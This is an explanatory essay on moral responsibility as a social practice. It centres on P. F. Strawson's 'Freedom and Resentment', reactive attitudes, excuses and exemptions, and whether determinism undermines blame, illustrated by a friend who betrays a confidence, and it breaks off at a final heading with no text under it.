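# Moral responsibility as a social practice: blame, control and what brain science can change

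## What does it mean to call responsibility a social practice?

Moral responsibility is the standing that makes a person a fit target of praise, blame or a demand for an explanation. For a long time philosophers studied it mainly as part of the problem of free will, asking what control people need over their actions and whether anyone could have it if natural law settles everything in advance. In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", the British philosopher P. F. Strawson started instead with the regard people demand from one another and the resentment or gratitude they feel in response to how others treat them. Many philosophers have since come to call responsibility a social practice, meaning roughly an activity with its own moves and rules, which people learn from each other and carry on together. The phrase covers several claims, and accepting one does not necessarily mean accepting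 the others.

Suppose Ruth tells her friend Daniel, in confidence, that she is ill and may have to give up her job. Daniel tells one of her colleagues, and soon her whole office knows. Brink and Nelkin (2024), in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, count this sort of indiscretion among the common occasions for blaming a friend. To decide whether Daniel is responsible, we could ask whether he remembered his promise, whether he could have kept quiet, and perhaps what was happening in his brain when he spoke. Or we could look at the friendship and ask what Ruth may demand of him, whether he disregarded that demand, and whether he now owes her an apology.

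If Daniel had talked while coming round from an anaesthetic, Ruth would drop her complaint, so what she may demand of him depends on facts about him. Philosophers disagree about why those facts matter, though people don't have to settle this in ordinary life. The facts may make Daniel responsible by themselves, in which case Ruth is only recognizing this when she resents him. Or they may bear on responsibility only because people look for them when making demands on one another.

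### The basic terms

Daniel's remark caused the leak, and so did the colleague's gossip. A four-year-old who repeated the story at nursery would also have caused a leak. Causal responsibility requires only bringing something about, while moral responsibility requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They certainly caused it, but it is doubtful that they are to blame. Everyday English blurs this distinction. People blame the weather for a closed road, and they say that Daniel "had a responsibility" to keep quiet, which means only that he ought to have done so.

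Holding Daniel responsible means responding to him in a certain way, if only inwardly, such as by resenting him, rebuking him or asking him what he was thinking. He is responsible if he has the status that makes such responses appropriate. Either can easily occur without the other. Ruth may never learn who talked, and then Daniel is responsible although nobody holds him responsible. She may also blame the wrong friend. Or she may have let slip a secret of Daniel's last year, which would make it hypocritical for her to rebuke him, even though he deserves a rebuke from somebody.

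A person can also be responsible in general without being responsible for a given act. Calhoun (2024), in *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons*, treats this general status as the default in social life. People who hire a babysitter or sit on a train among strangers presume that the others have it, and want evidence only before judging that someone, such as a toddler, lacks it. Daniel would keep the status even if he had a good excuse this time. Calhoun also thinks that philosophers have tied the status too closely to blame. The example supports this, because Ruth was already treating Daniel as a responsible person when she confided in him, before he had done anything she could complain about.

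Philosophers disagree about what blame is. Some identify it with an emotion such as resentment, yet people seem able to blame a politician of a distant century without feeling much. Others identify it with a judgement that the person acted badly, but Ruth can coherently think Daniel blameworthy without blaming him. Brink and Nelkin propose that blame is an aversive attitude towards someone, resting on the belief that the person is blameworthy. On their account, people normally express this attitude through rebukes, cold shoulders and demands for an apology, but they can also blame someone without showing it.

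Desert is what a person merits because of what they did, whatever good or harm would come of giving it to them. If Ruth's anger would make Daniel more careful in future, that gives her a reason to show it but doesn't affect whether he deserves it. If he deserves her anger, he deserves it even if he will never hear another secret. When responsibility sceptics say that no one is ever responsible, they mean that no one deserves blame. Many of them are happy to keep some of the useful things that blame does.

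Most accounts set two conditions for being responsible for an act. The knowledge condition, which philosophers often call the epistemic condition, concerns what the person was aware of or should have been aware of. Daniel fails it if he had every reason to think that Ruth had already told her office. The control condition requires that the person have enough control over the act, which Daniel lacked if the anaesthetic made him talk. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines free will as the kind of control people need in order to be responsible. Theories differ on how much control is enough and what kind is needed. On one influential family of views, the person needs reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for acting and to act on them.

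### Determinism and mechanism

Two quite different ideas from science seem to threaten control, and they often go about as one. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Roskies and Nahmias (2016), in *"Local determination", even if we could find it*, give the standard definition. Let P be a complete statement of the state of the universe at some time, and L a complete statement of its laws. The universe is deterministic if and only if, for every later event E,

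necessarily, if P and L, then E.

Let P describe the year 1900. If determinism is true, then P and L between them entail that Daniel will talk at that dinner.

Determinism is a thesis about the whole world, so P has to cover all of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Mary stays outdoors a little longer because a bright blue star has caught her eye. A month earlier, the star's light had not yet entered the solar system, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that date would not have settled what she did. Determinism does not imply that anyone could predict Daniel's remark, since the calculation may be beyond any creature inside the universe. It also differs from fatalism, which holds that the secret would have come out no matter what Daniel did, whereas in a deterministic world it comes out because of what he did. Philosophers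 and physicists disagree about whether determinism is true, and even about whether anyone could find out.

Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. If the state of the world in 1900 already determined that Daniel would talk, incompatibilists argue, then talking was not up to him in the way responsibility requires. Neither side has to take a view on whether determinism is true.

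A mechanistic explanation is more local. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are causally responsible for some phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation of Daniel's indiscretion would describe the cells and circuits that brought the story to mind, failed to suppress it and activated the muscles he used to speak.

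That definition doesn't require the parts to behave deterministically. They may work by chance, or their arrangement may be unstable. Accumulator models of decision, which Roskies and Nahmias discuss, illustrate how this could happen in a brain. In these models, activity builds up until it crosses a threshold and the person acts, and spontaneous fluctuations in the background activity can affect when that happens. Suppose Daniel's brain works like this and the fluctuations are pure chance. If the evening were run again from the same starting point, he might keep quiet. Determinism would be false, but the mechanistic explanation would be just as good. If physicists later found that the fluctuations had fixed causes after all, nobody would have to withdraw the model. Determinism also doesn't depend on anyone having a mechanistic explanation, because P and L could entail Daniel's remark even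 if no one knew which parts of his brain produced it.

The two ideas also worry people for different reasons. Determinism suggests that Daniel's remark was settled before he was born, while a mechanistic account suggests that his neurons produced it and that his own thoughts about Ruth and her trust played no part. Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, describes the second worry as a fear that the real causes of action "bypass" conscious mental life, and argues that it troubles most people more than determinism itself. Determinism does not imply bypassing, since Daniel's deliberations could be among the causes of his remark. It is less obvious whether a mechanistic explanation implies it, because that depends on whether deliberating is part of what the mechanism does.

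### Three claims under one name

*Social Dimensions of Moral Responsibility* (Hutchison, Mackenzie and Oshana, 2018) describes a recent "social" turn in the theory of responsibility, away from the old concern with free will and determinism. According to the book, this turn includes interest both in what passes between people when they blame and answer one another and in how a person's surroundings support the capacities that responsibility requires. *Two ways of socializing moral responsibility* (Holroyd, 2018) further distinguishes the thesis that social practices constitute responsibility from the question of why anyone should want such practices. It helps to separate three claims when asking what brain science could change.

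The explanatory claim is that being responsible is explained by the practice of holding people responsible. As Cuypers states it, people are responsible for what they did if and only if some reactive attitude towards them would be a fitting response to it, and they are responsible *because* it would be fitting. ("Reactive attitudes" is Strawson's name for responses, such as resentment and gratitude, to the good or ill will that people show.) Almost everyone can accept the "if and only if". If Daniel is responsible for betraying Ruth, then resentment is, other things equal, appropriate, and vice versa. The disagreement is about the "because". On the rival view, which Cuypers calls the ledger view, Daniel's responsibility consists in the betrayal being part of his moral record, as if someone had entered it against his name, and resentment is appropriate because the betrayal is on that record.

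De Mesel and Heyndels, in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, report that followers of Strawson often present the explanatory claim as a reversal, since one would expect the facts to govern the practices, but on this view the practices fix the facts. De Mesel (2021), in *Being and Holding Responsible*, lists philosophers who take a middle position, that the facts and the practices depend on each other, and defends a version of it. Neither view has to mean that Daniel is responsible whenever Ruth is angry with him. The explanatory claim concerns appropriate responses, and the hard part for anyone who accepts it is explaining what makes a response appropriate if no independent fact about Daniel's responsibility does.

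The capacity claim holds that social relations build, sustain or partly constitute the abilities that responsibility requires. The weakest version, that they build these abilities, is hard to deny, since somebody taught Daniel what a confidence is. A stronger version adds that he still needs other people to help him stay discreet, for instance a wife who catches his eye across the table when he is about to say too much. The strongest version counts her as part of the ability itself. Levy (2018), in *Socializing Responsibility*, accepts the strongest version for some cases, and complains that most theories ignore how agency is "partially realized by a scaffold that extends beyond our skins".

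The immunity claim is that findings about inner mechanisms cannot undermine the practice of holding people responsible. Strawson argued for something close to this about determinism, partly on the ground that the commitment to ordinary human relationships is "too thoroughgoing and deeply rooted" for a general theory to dislodge. On one reading, the claim is surely false. If a scan showed that a tumour had destroyed Daniel's ability to keep anything to himself, Ruth would have good reason to reconsider her judgment of him. A defender should therefore say that findings about the brain can change the verdict on a particular person, by supplying grounds that the practice already recognises, but cannot show the whole practice to be a mistake.

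A philosopher can hold any one of these claims and reject the other two. Someone who accepts only the explanatory claim might say that Daniel is responsible because resentment of him is appropriate, and that the self-command which makes it appropriate is entirely a feature of his own mind. That person could also reject the immunity claim. Perhaps the practice has a rule against blaming people who lacked a certain sort of control. If scientists then showed that nobody ever has that control, all blame would break the practice's own rule. Some of Strawson's sympathetic readers hold a position close to this. McGeer (2014) observes that several philosophers who broadly adopt Strawson's approach still find no adequate reply in it to incompatibilists who worry about what ultimately grounds the practice.

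Someone who believes in the ledger can accept that Daniel's discretion depends on his wife's presence, and even that the couple as a unit has the control, and still insist that the fault is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's resentment. She need not accept immunity either. If anything, the capacity claim gives scientists more places to look for missing control, since they could study what happens to people like Daniel when the support disappears. Immunity also doesn't require a social premise. A believer in immaterial souls may think that Daniel's soul made the choice on its own, so nothing in his neurons could bear on whether he deserves blame.

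People often make these claims together, partly because the explanatory claim seems to imply the immunity claim. The argument is that if there is no independent fact about responsibility that people could get wrong, no discovery could show that the practice is mistaken. This follows only if taking part in the practice involves no assumptions about how people work inside, and the example gives some reason to doubt that. When Ruth blames Daniel, she assumes that he knew what he was doing and could have stopped himself. Whether a general finding about brains could falsify the second assumption is a separate question from whether responsibility depends on practice, and neither answer depends on how much help Daniel needs from his wife. The later sections therefore test the three claims separately.

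## What did Strawson argue in "Freedom and Resentment"?

The best-known defence of the immunity claim, at least where determinism is concerned, is a lecture that P. F. Strawson, who worked mainly on language and metaphysics, gave to the British Academy on 9 May 1962. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) took an unusual approach to the debate about determinism by asking what people resent in each other and what makes them stop resenting it.

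### Optimists and pessimists

Strawson describes a dispute between optimists, who hold that blame, punishment and moral condemnation still have a point if determinism is true, and pessimists, who hold that determinism would leave these practices without justification. McKenna and Russell, in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, match the labels to compatibilists and incompatibilists, but Strawson's optimist is specifically a compatibilist who justifies blame by its effects on behaviour. Strawson cites the British philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith as an example. He also mentions moral sceptics, who think the notion of guilt is confused whether or not determinism is true. He places himself in another group, those who do not know what the thesis of determinism is.

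Strawson praised Bennett's exposition of the lecture in print, and Bennett's *Accountability (II)* (2008) explains why the optimist's view is attractive. Suppose a man commits a murder because of a brain tumour that would make almost anyone violent. No threat would have deterred him, so blaming him would achieve nothing, whereas blaming a healthy murderer might deter him next time. The same reasoning exempts babies and people under torture from blame. The optimist therefore identifies roughly the right people as responsible and can explain why they are.

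Strawson presents the dispute as an exchange between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist objects that just punishment implies guilt, guilt implies responsibility, responsibility implies freedom, and freedom implies that determinism is false. The optimist answers that this freedom is only the absence of conditions such as compulsion, insanity and innate incapacity, and that determinism is compatible with their absence. The pessimist replies that the guilty person must really deserve the punishment, which requires that the person's will was freely identified with the act. The optimist accepts this, but says that people often decide to do things, know what they are doing and act for the reasons they think they have, and that determinism is compatible with all of this too.

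The pessimist then asks why freedom of that kind should justify blame. The optimist can only repeat that blaming people who have it is an effective way of regulating behaviour. Strawson thinks the pessimist is right to be dissatisfied, because effectiveness is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it. Ruth could be certain that Daniel will never repeat a secret again, and that nobody else would learn from his example, and still think he deserved a rebuke.

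McKenna and Russell report a similar objection from C. A. Campbell, a leading pessimist of the period, that children and animals respond to rewards and punishments although nobody holds them morally responsible. Bennett adds that someone applying moral pressure purely as therapy could do it cheerfully, while blame involves something like hostility. He also points out that optimists never propose replacing gratitude with techniques for encouraging further favours, though their reasoning seems to apply equally to it.

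Strawson proposes that the optimist put back what their account leaves out, and that in return the pessimist stop insisting that the missing part requires determinism to be false.

### The demand for good will

To find the missing element, Strawson sets punishment aside and looks at how people react when they deal directly with each other. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt or malice, but only in the second case will I resent it. Similarly, I am grateful to someone who meant to help me, but not to someone whose plans helped me only as a side effect, perhaps one they regretted. Sometimes the benefit or injury lies entirely in the attitude, as with good manners or a deliberate snub.

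In these cases, people react to the quality of the other person's will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference that the action shows. Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, illustrates this by comparing people with objects. A driver who finds a flat tyre is frustrated, but she resents it only if she believes somebody let the air out on purpose.

Strawson says that we demand some degree of good will or regard from the people we deal with, and that the form it must take depends on the relationship. Ruth expects more discretion from Daniel than from a stranger who overhears her on a train. For Strawson, to demand regard from Daniel is to be liable to resent him if he withholds it, even if Ruth never says or even thinks the demand. He writes that "the making of the demand *is* the proneness to such attitudes". On his account, when Daniel asks Ruth to forgive him, he admits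 that she could properly resent the attitude he showed, and he disowns that attitude for the future. If she forgives him, she accepts this and gives up her resentment.

The reactive attitudes come in three families. Personal ones, such as resentment and gratitude, respond to how others treat oneself. Others respond on behalf of someone else: a colleague who hears what Daniel did may be indignant although he did nothing to her. Strawson calls these "vicarious", and reserves the word "moral" for them. Self-reactive attitudes, such as guilt, remorse and the sense of obligation, correspond to the demands people make on themselves for the sake of others. In Hieronymi's formula, a reactive attitude is

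p's reaction to the quality of q's will towards r.

A reactive attitude is personal if the person who holds it is responding to how someone treated them, self-reactive if they hold it toward themselves for how they acted, and vicarious if they hold it toward another person for how that person treated a third.

Strawson also remarks in the lecture that one can feel indignation on one's own account, which does not quite fit the formula. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*, conclude that the families differ in the kind of demand behind them. Resentment reflects a personal demand, while indignation reflects a demand that a society or group makes on its members, so others in the group can be expected to share it. On this reading, Ruth can feel both at once, resentment as the friend Daniel let down and indignation as a member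 of a circle where people keep confidences. It also implies that resenting someone for not loving you back is not a way of holding them *morally* responsible, since no shared rule requires love.

Strawson thinks the three families of attitudes have common roots and could hardly exist apart. He imagines a man who resents every slight to himself and fully acknowledges what he owes to others, but is never indignant on anyone else's behalf. Such a man would think that only he had a general claim on other people's regard, and that only he owed such regard to others. Strawson calls him a "moral solipsist" and doubts that he is even a conceptual possibility.

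### Excuses and exemptions

The rest of Strawson's argument depends on how certain pleas make resentment fade. He divides these pleas into two groups, which later writers call excuses and exemptions.

Strawson's examples of excuses include "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". These pleas differ, since someone who was pushed did not act at all, while someone who had no alternative may have acted deliberately and with regret. If we accept any of them, we see the person as not, or not fully, responsible for this injury, because it was consistent with the regard we demand, but we still see him as fully responsible in general. If Daniel had good reason to think that Ruth had already told the office, she has no cause to resent the remark, but she still expects consideration from him and may resent the next thing he does. Strawson stresses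 that offering and accepting excuses is part of ordinary relationships, since things often go wrong between people who wish each other well.

Exemptions change how we see the person. Some do so only for a time, as when a friend pleads "He wasn't himself", or says that he had been under great strain lately or was acting on a hypnotist's suggestion. Strawson discusses these briefly, saying that we normally deal with people under normal stresses, and so do not react to what they do under abnormal ones as we otherwise would. He is more concerned with people who are psychologically abnormal or morally undeveloped, even though their circumstances are normal. His examples, in the language of 1962, include "He's only a child", "He's a hopeless schizophrenic" and "That's purely compulsive behaviour on his part". In these cases the ordinary demand for regard lapses, in some or all respects, and the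 reactive attitudes tend to lapse with it. Hieronymi has come to think that the label "exemption" is misleading, and instead describes these as cases in which we stop responding to the quality of a person's will.

### The objective attitude

Strawson uses the term "objective attitude" for what takes the place of the reactive attitudes. Someone who takes this attitude towards another person sees them as a case for policy or treatment, to be managed, cured, trained or perhaps just avoided. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness or the love that two adults feel for each other. If my attitude to you is wholly objective, I may fight you, talk to you or even negotiate with you, but I cannot quarrel with you and can only pretend to reason with you.

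The two outlooks are in tension, but they don't completely exclude each other. Parents of young children have to combine them, and people can also take the objective attitude towards a normal adult, whether as an aid to policy, out of intellectual curiosity, or as a refuge from what Strawson calls "the strains of involvement". Ruth might get through a week of working alongside Daniel by thinking of him as a man who gets drunk easily and needs to be liked, and planning around that. Bennett remarks that one can dispel indignation by regarding the offender as "a case". But according to Strawson, people cannot normally keep this up for long. If the strain continues, Ruth will have to do something else, such as ending the friendship.

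### Could determinism make resentment inappropriate?

Strawson then asks whether accepting determinism would, or should, end the reactive attitudes. He thinks he can answer without knowing exactly what determinism is, because any coherent version must use "determined" in a sense that would apply to all behaviour if the thesis is true. So he looks at what already leads people to give up resentment, and asks whether determinism would make any of these considerations apply to everyone.

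He starts with excuses:

1. An excuse removes resentment by showing that an injury was consistent with the regard we demand, for instance because the person did not know about it or had an acceptable reason for causing it.
2. Determinism does not imply that everyone who causes an injury is ignorant of it, has an acceptable reason for it, or satisfies some other excuse.
3. So determinism does not excuse every injury.

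Strawson says that if every injury had an excuse, it would be because everyone had good will, not because determinism was true. Even if the state of the world in 1900 settled that Daniel would talk, it may also have settled that he would do so because he did not much care what happened to Ruth. Strawson adds that excuses could not have answered his question anyway, because an excuse removes one reaction on one occasion and he is asking about reactive attitudes in general.

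That leaves exemptions:

1. We exempt people when abnormality or immaturity makes them unable to take part in ordinary adult relationships.
2. No thesis can imply that abnormality is the universal condition unless it contradicts itself.
3. So determinism cannot exempt everyone.

Hieronymi takes "ordinary" here to mean something like statistically ordinary, so human beings cannot all be outliers, whatever turns out to be true of all of them. Strawson concedes that the argument may look "too facile". De Mesel (2022) recounts in *Taking the Straight Path* that in 1995 Strawson accepted an objection to this part of the lecture. The objection was that even if determinism does not mean that any of the usual pleas apply, it might by itself make resentment inappropriate.

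There is another way in which determinism might matter, because people can look objectively on normal adults too. Perhaps those who accepted determinism would come to see everyone in this way all the time. Strawson thinks this is the only possibility left worth considering, and replies:

1. Accepting determinism could do away with the reactive attitudes only by leading us to take the objective attitude to everyone, always.
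2. Being involved in ordinary relationships means being open to the reactive attitudes, so a life without any of them would be a life without such relationships.
3. Human commitment to these relationships goes too deep for a theoretical conviction to dislodge it.
4. So giving up the reactive attitudes altogether is, for people as they are, "practically inconceivable".

Strawson thinks human beings would be incapable of always taking an objective attitude toward one another, even if some general truth gave them a theoretical reason to do so. He does not say that doing so would be self-contradictory.

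A further argument concerns the reasons people have when they do take the objective attitude:

1. If determinism is true, then normal and abnormal behaviour are determined in the same sense.
2. We take the objective attitude towards an abnormal person because of an incapacity, such as living in a world of delusion, and towards a normal person for relief, for policy or out of curiosity.
3. So in neither case do we take it because we think the behaviour is determined in a sense that might apply to everyone.

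Two examples later in the lecture support this. The first is a growing child. Parents begin by training a small child and end up reasoning and quarrelling with an adult, and in between they do some of both. They may scold a three-year-old partly as a rehearsal for the real blame to come. The child becomes responsible little by little, with many borderline cases. But the question of whether behaviour is determined does not seem to allow borderline answers, and Strawson thinks it would be grotesque to describe growing up as a patchy escape from determinism.

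The other example is a psychoanalyst's patient. The analyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to the patient, but the treatment aims to make this unnecessary. People naturally describe this as restoring the patient's freedom, meaning that conscious purposes will come to explain behaviour that only unconscious purposes explained before. Suppose the treatment works and it is once more appropriate for the patient's friends to be annoyed with him. If determinism is true, his behaviour is as determined now as it was before. Determinism therefore cannot have been the reason for treating his neurotic behaviour objectively, since that reason would still apply after the cure.

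Strawson then applies the same arguments to indignation and the other vicarious attitudes, with the same results. He finds it even harder to imagine a world in which people still resented injuries to themselves but had lost all indignation on behalf of others, since everyone in it would be close to the moral solipsist. He says that, as general human capacities, the two kinds of attitude "stand or lapse together".

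### Would it be rational to give the attitudes up?

A critic may protest that all this concerns what people do or could do, when the real question is what it would be rational to do if determinism were true. Strawson gives two replies. One is that the critic has failed to understand what sort of commitment this is:

1. Within the general framework of reactive attitudes, we can ask whether a particular reaction is justified, and we can criticise or redirect it.
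2. The framework itself comes with the existence of human society, and it is not in our nature to be able to abandon it.
3. It is useless to ask whether it would be rational to do what we are by nature unable to do.
4. So the framework as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification".

Ruth can therefore ask whether she is being unfair to Daniel, and her friends can tell her that she is. But on this view nobody can judge from outside all such reactions whether people are entitled to have them.

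In a footnote Strawson compares this with induction, which means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. For example, everyone expects bread to go on nourishing them because it has done so before. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that no reasoning can justify this habit without taking it for granted. Strawson calls the commitment to induction "original, natural, non-rational (not *irrational*)", and says we could not give it up. Yet people can still criticise a hasty generalisation and improve their methods of testing. In a book on logic ten years earlier, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that asking whether induction is rational is like asking whether the law is legal. We can ask whether a particular by-law is legal, but not whether the law as a whole is, because "legal" means in accordance with the law. The lecture relies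 less on the meaning of words and more on human nature than the book does. McKenna and Russell trace this approach to Hume and his contemporary Thomas Reid. Strawson himself, in a 1985 book, credited Reid with drawing the parallel between belief in an external world and moral response.

His other reply grants the critic, for the sake of argument, the choice that he thinks people cannot have:

1. Suppose we could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes or give them all up.
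2. We could choose rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life, "its enrichment or impoverishment".
3. The truth or falsity of determinism would have no bearing on whether the choice was rational.
4. So determinism would not give us a reason to give them up even then.

Some philosophers think that if determinism were true, it would be rational to abandon the reactive attitudes. Strawson finds it ironic that they have never managed to explain how its falsity would make it rational to keep them. He also grants that people might be more purely rational if they were objective about each other more of the time, but he says it would not necessarily be rational to choose to become so.

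### What each side has to give up

The optimist describes blame and punishment in terms of policy, treatment and control, as if society took a wholly objective attitude to offenders. Strawson thinks the pessimist is right to be shocked by this picture, because it leaves out part of what condemnation and responsibility mean and also seems to recommend a change in how people live. He thinks it would be hard to confine this attitude to offenders, and that if it spread to everyone, the recommendation could be addressed only to the authorities.

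The missing element is the web of reactive attitudes. When people are indignant with an offender, they withdraw part of their good will and become readier to accept that the offender should suffer. But they still regard the offender as a member of the moral community who has broken its demands, which the objective attitude does not involve. Offenders who feel guilty may in turn accept their punishment as no more than their due. Strawson argues that these attitudes give words such as "desert" and "guilt" the meaning that the optimist leaves out by speaking only of social utility. Optimists and pessimists both already know that people have these attitudes, whatever the truth about determinism. Strawson does not claim that strong feelings always accompany punishment, or that people should put up with punishments they know to be indiscriminate or useless.

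The pessimist therefore does not need a special kind of freedom. Strawson doubts that anyone can say clearly what such freedom would be. Even if someone could, it would still be unclear why having it should make a person a proper object of blame. Pessimists sometimes reply that they simply see that blame is fitting when the person was free in this sense, an idea Strawson dismisses as "a pitiful intellectualist trinket". He thinks both sides "over-intellectualize the facts", the optimist by basing blame on a calculation of its consequences and the pessimist by basing it on a general metaphysical truth.

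### Other cultures and psychological research

Strawson admits that his descriptions may reflect "local and temporary features of our own culture". History and anthropology have shown how much the attitudes vary, and he thinks this should make philosophers wary of treating the forms they know as essential to morality. But he doubts that we could recognise anything as a human society if it had no form of these attitudes. Hieronymi takes him to allow a good deal of variation. The members of another society might not demand that people say "please", and they might feel some special form of disappointment where we feel resentment. But on her reading, any society must have some system of demands for regard, which its members uphold by reacting to one another's good or ill will.

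Strawson regards the findings of psychology as more important. They have given people good reason to distrust many particular cases of blame, because such reactions are especially prone to self-deception, shifting guilt on to others and unconscious sadism. If Ruth discovered that she was furious with Daniel mostly because she was ashamed of being ill, she would have reason to reconsider her anger. Strawson accepts that this kind of research may lead people to change or redirect their attitudes, and may even make it desirable that they do. He thinks it unlikely that a better understanding of the attitudes will make them disappear altogether, though he allows that this is perhaps not inconceivable. He also warns philosophers against being so impressed by the prestige of these sciences that they think they are detached, as human beings, from the attitudes that scientists study with detachment.

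Strawson ends by conceding that the optimist's view is right, once it has been radically modified. Blame and punishment do regulate behaviour, and if people find that a practice of blaming doesn't have the effects they expected, they may have good reason to change or drop it. But he insists that these practices express our attitudes and are not merely devices for controlling each other, and that we can't understand how they work if we forget this. A rebuke from Ruth may well make Daniel more careful, but largely because he takes it as a sign that she is hurt and thinks badly of what he did.

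## Does Strawson's argument answer the worry about determinism?

Strawson argued that even if determinism were true, none of the ordinary grounds for giving up resentment would apply to everyone, and that people could not give it up altogether. Incompatibilists have objected to both claims, and they have separate arguments that nobody whose actions were determined could deserve blame.

### Could everyone be incapacitated?

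Strawson's quickest argument was that determinism cannot exempt everyone, because we exempt people for being abnormal and not everyone can be abnormal. Russell (2011), in *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*, objects that this confuses abnormality with incapacity. A deluded man is unusual, but we exempt him because he can't tell what is going on around him. If a virus left every adult equally deluded, nobody would be abnormal, but we would have the same reason to exempt them all. Incompatibilists can therefore say, without contradiction, that determinism would show everyone to lack some capacity that responsibility requires.

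Strawson thought that nobody could coherently describe the capacity that people worried about determinism usually have in mind, a freedom to act outside the chain of natural causes. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, points out that this does not answer a sceptic, who can agree that such freedom is impossible and conclude that nobody is responsible. Strawson needed to say which capacities are enough for responsibility, but his lecture offers only scattered hints, such as a sense of reality, a moral sense and the ability to be reasoned with.

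In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Hieronymi (2020) defends the original argument. As Heyndels explains in *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, Hieronymi thinks Strawson was right to treat only outliers as abnormal, because what people can demand of each other depends partly on what people are generally like. She imagines a society whose members naturally have only as much self-restraint, attention and memory as we have when fairly drunk. They would expect less of one another but still make some demands, and an indiscretion like Daniel's might not count as disregard. If human memory and attention improved, people would expect more. So a limitation that everyone shares would change what people demand of each other, but it wouldn't remove those demands altogether.

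Hieronymi also draws on a 1961 paper in which Strawson argued that any society needs a minimal set of rules that its members regularly keep. This suggests a reply to the virus example. If the deluded people could still live together, they would make demands that most of them could meet. Otherwise they would have no society, and so no practice of blame to justify.

Hieronymi denies it follows that whatever is usual is morally acceptable, because people can defend standards that nearly everyone around them violates, though others may treat them as a problem or a curiosity. But her reading leaves a difficulty about determinism. Even in the drunken society, some people will break the lowered demands, and if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settled that they would. Lowering the demands again wouldn't help, since the incompatibilist objects to blaming anyone who was determined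 to break a demand, however modest it is. Hieronymi shows how a society could adapt to poor memory or weak self-control. She would also have to show that a society could adapt in the same way to lacking the capacity that incompatibilists say determinism rules out.

### The argument Strawson withdrew

In 1995 the Indian Council of Philosophical Research published a collection of essays on Strawson with his replies. One contributor, Rajendra Prasad, accepted that determinism does not imply any of the familiar pleas. He asked why that should settle the matter. De Mesel reproduces his reconstruction of Strawson's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

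1. If one of the familiar pleas applies, resentment is inappropriate.
2. It is not the case that if determinism is true, one of those pleas applies.
3. So it is not the case that if determinism is true, resentment is inappropriate.

This argument is invalid. Rain makes a street wet, and a burst pipe does not cause rain, but a burst pipe still makes the street wet. Determinism might likewise make resentment inappropriate even when none of the familiar pleas applies, perhaps because nobody could then act otherwise. Strawson could repair the argument by adding that *only* the familiar pleas make resentment inappropriate, but he would then be assuming that determinism makes no difference, which is what he set out to prove.

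Strawson agreed that his argument was "either invalid or question-begging". De Mesel knows of no other place where he took back a claim made in the lecture. He also followed Prasad's advice to argue directly that freedom is compatible with determinism. He conceded that we can rightly judge people for an action only if they could have acted, and chosen to act, otherwise. De Mesel finds six conditions in his explanation of what this means:

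- Nothing inside or outside them overwhelmingly compelled them.
- They had the material and mental resources to do otherwise.
- They had the opportunity to do otherwise.
- They knew what they were doing.
- They were aware of other possibilities.
- They chose in the light of their beliefs, attitudes and preferences.

Strawson thought that people could meet all of these conditions in a deterministic world. In another late work he explained that when we say a man could easily have helped, we usually mean that he did not lack particular things such as strength or money, not that there was no natural obstacle of any kind. If someone protests that helping wasn't in his nature, we are likely to think worse of the man. Ruth would hardly be less angry to hear that discretion was not in Daniel's nature.

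De Mesel doesn't think this is a major change of view. He takes the six conditions to describe how the concept of responsibility works, and the reactive attitudes to help explain why people have the concept at all. They have it because they care about the good or ill will that others show them. Compulsion matters to responsibility because it affects what an action shows about someone's will. On this reading, determinism would threaten responsibility only if it meant that nobody ever shows good will, ill will or indifference, which is much harder to believe. But an incompatibilist can agree that people in a deterministic world show disregard for each other and still deny that this is enough to make them deserve blame.

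Strawson's account requires the ability to do otherwise, so it also faces the objections to the view that people have this ability in a deterministic world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the best known, the Consequence Argument. According to this argument, if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events before we were born. Neither of these is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd imagines that Diana designs a person called Ernie. He asks why, if she really gave Ernie the freedom to do otherwise, she isn't nervous that he will use it in ways she doesn't want.

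Compatibilists can avoid these objections by denying that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a case in which Black is ready to make Jones perform an action if Jones shows any sign of not doing it. Jones does it on his own, so Black never intervenes. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise and yet is responsible. Incompatibilists reply that the example either takes determinism for granted or leaves Jones some alternative.

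John Martin Fischer accepts Frankfurt's conclusion and holds that responsibility requires only that people act from a reasons-responsive mechanism of their own. Strawson's lecture counted "They left him no alternative" as an excuse, and Fischer criticised it for leaving a gap, since determinism might seem to excuse everybody if it leaves nobody an alternative. Fischer's own view would fill this gap without the commitments that Strawson later took on.

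### Would it matter if people could not stop?

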